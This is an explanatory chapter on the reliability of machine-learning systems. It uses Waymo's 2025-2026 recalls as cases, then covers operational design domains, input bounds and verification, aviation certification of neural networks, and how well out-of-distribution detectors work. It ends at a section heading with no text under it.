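Four days later the company's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. No car had to go back to a dealer, because Waymo owns them all and had already applied the restriction. The form gives the share of vehicles with the defect as 100%, meaning that they all ran the affected system. This figure does not measure how often one of them would drive into a flood.

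Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the form on 6 May. NHTSA (2026) replied by letter, asking for an amended report describing one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had also entered closed sections of freeway. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' information about closures and their response to them.

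On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The company does not explain in the filing whether it had limited the April restriction to Phoenix or had already lifted it.

The second restriction lasted until Waymo had new software. The company began installing it on 16 June, started resuming freeway service on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

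The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents in Waymo's new recall documents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

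California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

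On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other, which followed a collision, concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. On 30 November it still had no repair for the closed-lane fault, and its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

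Some basic facts of these incidents are uncertain. Potter says three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. KQED, writing on 17 November, says this happened the previous week, which would fit the three incidents that Waymo dated to 9 November. The reports may describe the same three cars or two separate groups.

### Failed recognition or the wrong response

In an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while its red lights were still flashing. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a new version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, so it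 moved the car out of the way.

Waymo did not have to change the old feature for it to start causing problems. The roads and buses were the same, but one part of the software now received different information from another part. This resembles a distribution shift, except that it happened inside the car. A test of either part alone could easily have missed it.

The five recalls differ in the fault that Waymo describes:

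| Recall | What the cars did | Fault described | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped, then moved off too early | Wrong priorities after a change in prediction | Software update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Detected water, slowed and drove on | Inadequate response | Excluding times and places with a flood risk |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Entered closed ramps and lanes | Failed recognition, wrong priorities or both | Freeway restriction, then software update |
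| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | "Unusual circumstances" | Ending freeway rides |
| Traffic directed by hand, November 2026 | Responded wrongly to manual directions | Inadequate response | Software update |

In the flood case, a run-time monitor that only looked for unfamiliar inputs would have added little, because the software had already detected the danger but had no rule that made the car stop. Uncertain detection may also have contributed, since Waymo says that the car detected "potentially" untraversable water. If the software put the chance of deep water at 20%, for example, slowing down might have been its designed response. Engineers could fix that by making the reading more certain or by making the car stop at a lower probability.

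Waymo says its cars did not recognise the closure signs in the Phoenix incidents. In the Bay Area incidents, it says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding another hazard, or both. A car could have identified the cones correctly and still driven between them to avoid something else. Training on pictures of more construction zones might help with the first cause but not the second, which needs a change to how the software ranks hazards.

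None of the three filings from December 2025 to June 2026 identifies which components are neural networks. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank each time, although it discussed causes elsewhere on the form. NHTSA (2026) classed the component in the construction recall only as self-driving software. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a network received an unfamiliar scene, relied on a shortcut such as the usual look of an open lane, or produced a correct output that later software misused. The cases are good evidence that a system that works well in ordinary conditions can fail in uncommon ones, but weak evidence about the mechanisms that researchers have isolated in experiments.

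Incident counts are also a poor measure of how often the cars fail. The June filing describes 13 freeway incidents in April and May and mentions others, while the November documents list 11 in about six weeks. Judging whether the June update helped would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly in each period, which Waymo has not disclosed in the filings. The incidents are also not independent. Five cars failed in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, and all of them ran the same generation of software. If one car misreads a set of cones, the next may be more likely to repeat the mistake than a second human driver would be.

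Still, these records are unusually good. Waymo monitors its own fleet and found the first known school-bus incident that way, without a complaint or a citation. A company that sells a network to hundreds of hospitals may never hear about most of the network's errors.

### Restricting operation as an emergency remedy

The main advantage of a restriction is that engineers can impose it before they understand the fault. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood incident and on the day after the Bay Area incidents. It did not begin installing the software repair for construction zones until 28 days after the May restriction, and freeway service began to return after 37 days.

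A restriction has to use a boundary that someone can check in advance. Keeping cars off freeways is simple because freeways are on the map. Flooding is harder to avoid because the weather only indicates where it is likely. Waymo's rule will exclude some roads that stay dry, and it could miss a flood from a burst pipe on a sunny day. Closed lanes are harder still, because although a company can map planned closures, a crew may close a lane at short notice, and the cars had failed to recognise such lanes. Waymo therefore stopped all freeway rides, including the great majority in which no lane would have been closed.

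Restrictions also remove evidence about whether a repair works, since a car that stays off freeways cannot fail there. Before it allows the driverless cars back on freeways, the California DMV wants proof that their system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency has not published a timetable.

Proof of this kind takes a lot of driving. If the chance of a mistake at each closure is p, the chance of passing n closures without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake:

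(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The formula assumes that the closures are independent and similar to those the cars will meet later. Passing the same cones 3,000 times would meet the required count but show very little about how the cars handle other closures. Simulations and staged closures can add more cases, but the result then depends on how closely they resemble real ones. The cars that failed in October had already received the June update.

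The school-bus repair is also in doubt. Waymo updated its whole fleet in November 2025, but a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles because cars were still passing stopped buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the update. The update may have failed, or it may have fixed one cause and left others. Waymo's filing covered only cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon. Failing to detect the bus at all would be a different fault.

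### The incidents beside the crash record

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers.

The estimate is Waymo's own, but independent researchers have also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The two studies cover different distances and may count different crashes, so their figures of 82% and 68% could both be correct.

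The recalls do not show that these cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but they still matter even though the average is good. Loupia reported Waymo's estimate in September, before the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November. Including those incidents would have made no difference, because none involved a collision, and miles without a collision count as safe even when the car drives at speed past a road crew.

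Collisions in rare conditions would barely have changed the overall figure either. Suppose one in every 10,000 of the 271 million miles was driven in an active construction zone, or about 27,000 miles. At the average human rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 0.1 crashes in those zones. If Waymo's cars were twenty times as dangerous there, they would have about two. Adding two crashes to the 185 would leave the overall reduction at 82%.

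## How engineers set and enforce limits on a network's inputs

Waymo restricted its cars on flood-prone roads and freeways after they failed there. Engineers can also set limits before a system goes into service. They write down the conditions it should work in, called the operational design domain (ODD), test it in those conditions, and add software that checks whether each input meets them. For aircraft, Torens and Gupta (2025) list possible limits such as flying only between 10 am and 2 pm, staying within an altitude range, avoiding snow or fog, and keeping inside a boundary on the map.

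The simplest limits are range checks like the one on the factory's pumps. They need little computation, but they let through many combinations of readings that never occur in practice.

### What limits make possible

A test score applies only to the population its examples were drawn from, so engineers can define the permitted conditions first and then collect test examples that match them. Defining the conditions also lets engineers recognise when someone is using the network outside the tested range.

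Limits on inputs also let engineers prove facts about a network that hold for every input in a set, whereas a test checks only a finite number of inputs. Most useful claims about a ReLU network's output are false if the inputs have no bounds, because far from the training data the output usually keeps rising or falling in a straight line. With bounds, simple arithmetic can guarantee that a unit's output stays within a range. If two inputs each lie between 0 and 1, for example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 always gives a value between −2 and 3. A program can work out such ranges layer by layer until it reaches the network's output.

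These ranges are reliable but often too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two outputs as if they varied independently.

Researchers often try more exact methods on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are to carry on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly.

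In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove claims about such networks. One claim was that the networks never advise the drone to carry on when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it. The researchers defined this situation by bounds, including a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the other aircraft.

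Reluplex searches within the bounds for an input that violates the claim. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and once the program assumes which of them are on, only linear formulas remain. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, too many to check one by one, but the input bounds rule out most of them by forcing many units to stay on or stay off. The program proved the claim for all 42 networks to which the claim applied. It also found an input on which a network violated a different claim, about needless changes of advice.

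The proof covers only inputs within its narrow bounds. At those speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second, so engineers would need many more proofs to cover ordinary encounters. A proof about the network also assumes that the five readings are correct.

Limits also protect the computer's arithmetic. A signed 16-bit whole number cannot go above 32,767, and in many programs adding 1 to that gives −32,768. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight after a similar error. Software reused from Ariane 4 tried to store a value related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit number, but the value was too large because Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. A neural network can overflow in the same way because it adds up long lists of products.

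### A weight estimator for helicopters

Helicopters carry no sensor for their own weight. The current method adds up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and load, using deliberately pessimistic estimates. A better estimate would improve warnings about nearby terrain and help engineers judge how long parts will last. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, that estimates the weight.

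The network works from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, which the software samples twice a second during take-off. It uses 25 time steps, so each estimate depends on 350 numbers. Every parameter has a lower and an upper bound. The table follows an estimate through the software, for an imaginary helicopter that weighs 2,000 kg empty and may weigh at most 4,000 kg at take-off:

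| Step | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the inputs | Mark the output invalid if the inputs are outside the ODD | An altitude above the permitted maximum gives "invalid" |
| Scale each reading | (reading − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound) | 1,500 m, on a scale from 0 to 6,000 m, becomes 0.25 |
| Run the network | Clamp values inside it: below 0 becomes 0, above 1 becomes 1 | 1.3 becomes 1 |
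| Clamp the output | The same rule | 0.6 stays 0.6 |
| Convert to kilograms | empty weight + output × (maximum − empty weight) | 0.6 becomes 3,200 kg |

Scaling stops altitude, which runs into thousands of metres, from outweighing speed, which stays below 90 metres per second. The engineers took the scaling bounds from the sensors' specified ranges, not from the lowest and highest values in their data. If they had used the data, a flight higher than any in it would have had a scaled altitude above 1. With the fixed bounds, the value stays between 0 and 1, which helps the arithmetic, but the network still has not been trained on a flight that high.

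The ODD can be narrower than the sensors' ranges because the data may include too few flights in some conditions, or because the network may perform badly in them even with enough data. For example, an altimeter may work up to 6,000 metres while the engineers trust the weight estimate only up to 4,000. The rules can also combine parameters, such as by marking the output invalid when one reading is low and another is high. When the estimate is invalid, the system that receives it needs a fallback, such as the old pessimistic total. The design also includes a separate, trained detector for unfamiliar inputs.

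The clamps inside the network prevent a different problem. The network is an LSTM, a design that works through a series one time step at a time and carries some internal values forward. It updates each carried value c by

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

where g is a newly computed value, f sets how much of the old value to keep, and i sets how much of the new one to add. In the original version g had no upper limit. In the clamped version f, i and g all lie between 0 and 1. Since c starts at 0, it can rise by at most 1 per step and can never exceed 25.

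Valot and colleagues then computed the range of every layer, using the layer-by-layer method described above, and showed that all intermediate results fit the flight computer's number formats. They also capped the total size of the network's weights so that engineers can load a retrained network without changing the program around it. Clamping alters the network's answers, so engineers may need to train it further to recover its accuracy.

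### What the 99% requirement covers

The specification requires an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. The measured error on 2,110 test samples was 1.9%, which would be 76 kg for the imaginary helicopter. Individual estimates can have much larger errors, because the requirement limits only the average.

The test score applies to the aircraft only if the onboard network gives the same outputs as the one the engineers tested. They compared nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. On the test samples, eight matched the trained network's outputs bit for bit. The ninth rounded some sums differently.

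A second requirement concerns flights outside the test set. The average error over all permitted flights must, with at least 99% probability, lie within 5% of the test result, which raises the 3% limit to 3.15%. To check this, a computer drew 10,000 random samples from the test set, with repeats allowed within each, and calculated the average error of each sample. The upper end of the 99% range was below 2%.

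This calculation shows how much the average error depends on which flights happened to be in the test set. Because every new set comes from the same 2,110 samples, it cannot predict the average for a different mix of flights. Suppose the error is 1.5% on routine flights and 5.5% on flights with heavy loads in thin mountain air. If 90% of the test flights are routine, the average is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.9%. For an operator that flies heavy loads in the mountains half the time, the average would be 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 5.5 = 3.5%, which is over the limit even though every reading is within bounds.

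The 99% figure therefore holds only for flights in the same proportions as the test data. Valot and colleagues apply it to the whole "ODD population", which they define as any possible data in the ODD, but their calculation does not support that broad a claim. An operator with unusual routes would need to test the network on its own flights.

### What separate bounds let through

Bounds on 14 parameters define a 14-dimensional box, but real flights may fill very little of it because the readings depend on one another. For example, a helicopter that climbs fast with a heavy load needs a lot of engine power, so some combinations of climb rate and power never occur.

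Suppose real flights use only half the range of each of the 14 parameters once the others are fixed. Flights then occupy about (1/2)¹⁴, or 1 part in 16,384, of the box formed by the 14 ranges. Checking each parameter separately accepts the whole box. The half is an invented figure, but the fraction shrinks quickly with each added parameter whenever the parameters constrain one another.

That is for only one of the 25 time steps the network takes. A reading can't change much between steps, but a check on each value separately would accept an altitude of 0 metres followed half a second later by 6,000 metres. Engineers can easily catch this by also limiting the change from one reading to the next.

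When there are many sensors, limits set at the lowest and highest training values can reject ordinary inputs. Wider limits avoid this problem. Engineers can then add rules to exclude particular combinations of sensor values, but these rules exclude only the combinations that someone thought of.

### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, let recorded data draw the boundary. Each recorded set of conditions gets a score that is 1 at that exact point and fades towards 0 with distance, much like the bumps in a radial-basis network. The method combines the scores α₁ to α_N of the N records into one:

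α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If an input x scores 0.6 against each of two records and 0 against the rest, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Inputs with a combined score above a threshold count as inside the ODD. In the factory example, the cool pump that shook violently would score close to zero because no recorded pump had similar values for both readings. The method would therefore reject it without anyone writing a rule.

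The two most important settings are how fast each bump fades and the threshold. Christensen and colleagues base the fade rate on the typical gap between neighbouring records, so bumps are wide enough to join up where records are dense, and narrower around isolated ones. To set the threshold, they hold back some ordinary records and choose a value that excludes no more than an agreed share of them, such as 10%. The share excluded in use will stay within that limit only if later conditions come from the same population as the held-back records.

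The researchers tested the method on 622,110 recorded states from the vertical component of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They removed all the states in one region and measured what share of the points from that region the resulting ODD wrongly included. The convex hull of the remaining states included 54.7% of the points. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers gave it states from that region as examples of what to exclude.

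The tighter boundary also rejected many points inside the ODD that experts had defined. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of ordinary records, the method accepted only 59% of the validation points inside that ODD, and 46% for the system's horizontal component. Most of the rejected points were in regions the recordings did not cover. A warning system that used this boundary could switch off in conditions where it would have worked.

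A boundary of this kind also encloses conditions that are common in the data, even if they are unsafe. If the factory often ran pumps with failing bearings while it recorded data, the ODD will include those conditions. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method as a supplement to expert judgement. I expect it to be most useful for finding regions with no data, so that experts can decide whether to include them.

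### How a clamp can hide a failure

The clamp on the weight estimate limits the damage from a bad prediction, but it can also hide a fault. For the imaginary helicopter, no estimate can be wrong by more than 2,000 kg as long as the true weight is within the permitted range. If a faulty input leads the network to output 1.7, the unclamped estimate would be 5,400 kg, which anyone who saw it would know was wrong. The clamp reduces it to 4,000 kg, which is what a fully loaded helicopter weighs.

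The estimator's output can't exceed the maximum take-off weight, so it can't show that a helicopter is overloaded. The input rules can't reliably exclude overloaded helicopters either, because nobody has measured their weight.

Software that clamps an estimate can also record the original value and mark the estimate as invalid if clamping changed it by more than a small amount. This preserves the warning that an out-of-range value gives, but it would not catch a wrong estimate already within the limits.

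Clamping the inputs causes a similar problem. If the factory's software replaced every temperature above 80 °C with 80 °C, a pump at 110 °C would look like an ordinary warm pump. If the software rejected the reading instead, the mechanic would know to check the pump.

### What aviation authorities ask for

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, said that applicants should define the parameters of the ODD and have experts review their ranges and the dependencies between parameters. The permitted range of one parameter may vary with the value of another, which removes some of the empty corners of the box. The system should be able to check in operation that its inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. The distribution check matters in cases like that of the mountain operator, whose individual flights all pass the range check. EASA also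 wants checks on the network's outputs and confidence.

Test data should cover the whole ODD, but EASA does not settle how an applicant can show this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing each parameter's range into intervals and requiring at least one test for every relevant combination. For the vertical collision-avoidance system, the researchers start with 100 intervals of relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest. That makes 6.1 million combinations, before counting the system's previous advice. Their earlier experiments had supplied 1.97 million rows of data, which could cover at most a third of these combinations.

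Many of these combinations don't need testing. Two aircraft that each climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute can close the vertical gap between them by at most 107 feet a second. In the five seconds before their closest approach, a 1,000-foot gap can shrink by only about 530 feet, so they cannot collide. Such constraints removed roughly 60% of the combinations, and the method lists the untested ones that remain for engineers to run.

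Stefani and colleagues note that one test per combination is still weak evidence, because the network could fail elsewhere in the same small cell. A proof covering the whole cell would be stronger evidence, if the network is small enough to allow one.

EASA's paper is early guidance, not law. Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA's guidance gives developers limited help in turning assumptions about a flight into an ODD for a network. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the paper, which covers more autonomous systems and more kinds of machine learning, and took comments on it until 12 August. EASA (2026) also lists, in a paper for a September conference, a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, made in response to the EU's AI Act.

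Aviation engineers grade equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept only networks that engineers train on labelled examples before use, and none at level A or B. Valot and colleagues assume level C for their weight estimator.

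ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing, should turn these expectations into an industry standard. According to Valot and colleagues, it requires a network to meet its performance requirements on data not used in training or testing. It also requires engineers to specify the ODD along with requirements for performance, stability and robustness. The two bodies' presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning and excludes networks that keep learning in service and anything above level C. They then planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

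The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company picked it because a bad suggestion would do little harm (level D) and a pilot always decides whether to follow it. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network's ODD, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on what evidence would be enough. This agreement is of limited help to the next applicant, because a network with a more dangerous job would need more evidence.

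### Limits for road vehicles

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from driverless cars. SAE International's standard J3016, better known for its levels of driving automation, defines an ODD as the conditions a driving system is designed to operate in, including weather, place, time of day and type of road. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives developers a common vocabulary for roads, weather and traffic. Developers use these standards to describe the limits of their systems, but choose those limits themselves.

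Regulators sometimes set the limits. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention. It first allowed them to do so at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h from January 2023. When a car is about to leave the permitted conditions, it must signal the driver to take over.

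*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) contrasts the ODDs of road vehicles, which developers build from scenarios, with its own approach for aircraft, which starts from the data that a network receives. A passenger can tell from "motorway in light rain" where the car may drive, but software can't compare that description with a camera image until someone has specified how light rain looks to the camera. Software can easily enforce a bound on a sensor reading, but a pilot may learn very little from that bound about whether the system will work on today's flight.

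A car can also fail inside its ODD. Two other standards address such failures. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed, and UL 4600 calls for a written argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. That argument would cover both the flood on a 40 mph road and the cones on the freeway, whatever the ODD allowed.

### Controlling the scene and checking the data

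In a factory, engineers can often control the input instead of judging it afterwards. A camera that inspects bottle caps might sit in a box that shuts out daylight, with its own lamp, a rigid mount and a fixed exposure. A sensor triggers the camera when each bottle reaches the same spot. The pictures then differ mainly in the caps, so the network handles far less variation than one that works outdoors.

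Such a set-up still drifts as lamps dim and people bump into cameras. Engineers can leave a small printed target in view and have the software compare its brightness and position with stored values before each batch. If the target has moved, the line stops and someone straightens the camera.

The network also can't use a constant background as a shortcut for telling good caps from faulty ones, as long as the engineers photographed both in the same box under the same lamp.

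For numerical data, software can check each record before the network runs. Typical rules cover missing values, units, permitted categories and ranges, and the age of a reading. They catch many simple mistakes, but each rule has gaps. Suppose a new temperature sensor in the pump factory reports Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. A casing at 55 °C then reads 131, which is outside the permitted range of 40 to 80, so the range check rejects it. An idle pump at 10 °C reads 50, which is within the range, so the check accepts it. A rule that requires every sensor to report its unit would catch both errors.

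A sensor stuck at 52 °C also passes the range and unit checks. To catch the fault, the software has to compare readings over several hours and check whether the value has changed.

Missing readings need particular care. EASA's paper mentions filling gaps with the average value when engineers prepare training data, which can be reasonable for a few lost points among thousands. If the factory's software did the same while the monitor was running, the network would receive an average temperature for a pump with a broken temperature probe and keep giving answers about that pump.

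## How well run-time checks catch inputs the limits miss

A digital camera usually stores each pixel value as a number from 0 to 255, so a range check on the pixels would accept every picture the camera can take, including one taken with the lens cap on. Limits on other readings, such as an aircraft's position, would not detect a dirty lens. Engineers therefore add run-time monitors that compare each input, or the network's response to it, with the training data. These monitors catch most inputs that are obviously unlike the training data, but they miss many that differ more subtly and raise many false alarms.

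### How detectors score an input

Most detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

The simplest score is the network's confidence in its answer. A ReLU network's confidence can come arbitrarily close to 100% far from the training data, and it can also be high for ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. Confidence can also be low for a familiar input, such as a cat half hidden behind a sofa, because low confidence only means that no class scored far above the others.

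Distance-based detectors look at the network's internal values instead, usually those in the last layer before the class scores. The best-known one computes the Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, write as

d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here φ(x) is the list of internal values for input x, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ measures how much the values vary, individually and together, within a class. The detector rejects the input if its distance to the nearest class is too large. The joint check on paired measurements in quality control works the same way.

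Suppose a network has only two internal values, which average (6, 2) for cats and (2, 2) for dogs. Within each class, the values vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.25. An image's distance from a class is then the squared difference between its first value and the class average, plus four times the squared difference for the second value. If the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of familiar images have a distance below 6, so the engineers use 6 as the threshold.

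| Image | Internal values | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cat | (8, 2) | 4 | 36 | accepted |
| Toaster | (6, 4) | 16 | 32 | rejected |
| Aeroplane | (6.5, 2) | 0.25 | 20.25 | accepted |

On a chart, the large cat and the toaster are equally far from the average cat. The detector rejects only the toaster because the second value rarely varies that much among cats. It accepts the aeroplane because the network never had to learn anything that separates aeroplanes from cats. Li and colleagues found this problem in a real network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance at picking out dogs, because the network's internal values for cats and dogs overlapped.

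The distance also depends on the overall size of the internal values. Müller and Hein tested two networks on NINCO, a collection of pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The detector missed 58.2% of these pictures with the more accurate network and 31.3% with the less accurate one. In the more accurate network, pictures with small internal values got short distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black pictures often produce small values, so this detector could miss the lens cap. Scaling each picture's internal values to the same overall size before computing the distance improved detection consistently across 44 networks.

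A third kind of detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Engineers train the autoencoder on familiar inputs and use the error in the rebuilt input as a score, with a large error meant to signal an unfamiliar input. However, Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs far from its training data. Suppose a machine's second reading is always twice its first. An autoencoder could store the first reading and double it to get the second. After training on first readings from 1 to 4, it would rebuild (2, 7) as (2, 4), so the detector could catch the error, but it would rebuild (100, 200) perfectly, and the detector would miss it.

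A range check would accept (2, 7) and reject (100, 200), so each check catches the input that the other misses. Some inputs can still get past both. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) notes that autoencoders can also rebuild unfamiliar inputs that lie between groups of familiar ones, and a range check would accept many of those. Small, harmless changes can also cause false alarms. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) mentions that shifting a normal image by one pixel can produce a large error.

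Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting values and measure how much their answers differ. If five networks put the chance of a worn bearing at 15%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, the training data probably did not determine the answer. Using five networks takes five times as much computing, and networks trained on the same photographs may all learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues argue that neither disagreement nor confidence directly measures whether an input is unfamiliar.

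### Foreign objects and subtle shifts

Detectors do very well on pictures that look nothing like the training data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes one that uses a multimodal language model and misses 4.33% of such pictures on average.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, made a much harder test from mistakes in ImageNet itself. They found 655 pictures in its validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, such as a small striped fish, a Denison barb, labelled as an electric ray. They then tried 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. The table gives the share of foreign pictures that the best detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones:

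| Foreign pictures | ResNet50 (an older network) | EVA02-L (the most accurate of the eight) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 31.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% | 27.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% | 69.7% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each classifier and set of pictures after seeing the results, while an engineer has to choose one in advance. Errors in the older test sets make detectors look worse than they are. Many of the "foreign" pictures in these sets contain an ImageNet object, so a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. On hand-cleaned samples of eleven such sets, EVA02-L's average miss rate was 12.2%, compared with 22.6% on the full sets.

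A model that matches pictures with words can use a list of things outside its classes, rejecting any picture that fits the list better than it fits the names of its classes. Without a list, the best such model missed 71.8% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures. It missed 51.3% when a language model supplied about 20 close relatives of each class, and 6.0% when the list held the correct names of the foreign objects. The model could thus tell most of these objects from its own classes once someone had named them. But the list of close relatives worked poorly on other pictures. Eight models using it missed an average of 40.4% of the plants, compared with 1.2% when they used a list of words chosen to be far from ImageNet's classes.

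No detector is best for every network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Several of the top detectors did well with the original training method but much worse with some newer ones. Detection improved as classification accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the original network, but declined slightly beyond that. A factory that retrains its network for higher accuracy should therefore test its detector again.

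Subtle shifts are even harder to detect, because the objects are familiar and only the way the pictures were collected or made has changed. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that most detectors reached an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.59 on the repeated ImageNet test set. AUC is a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best classifier of 2019 lost almost 11 points of accuracy on those pictures, and a detector would have given little warning. On larger shifts, most detectors scored about 0.75.

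Detectors can do just as badly outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on networks that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had not been trained on examples of the shift had a median AUC within 0.01 of chance.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

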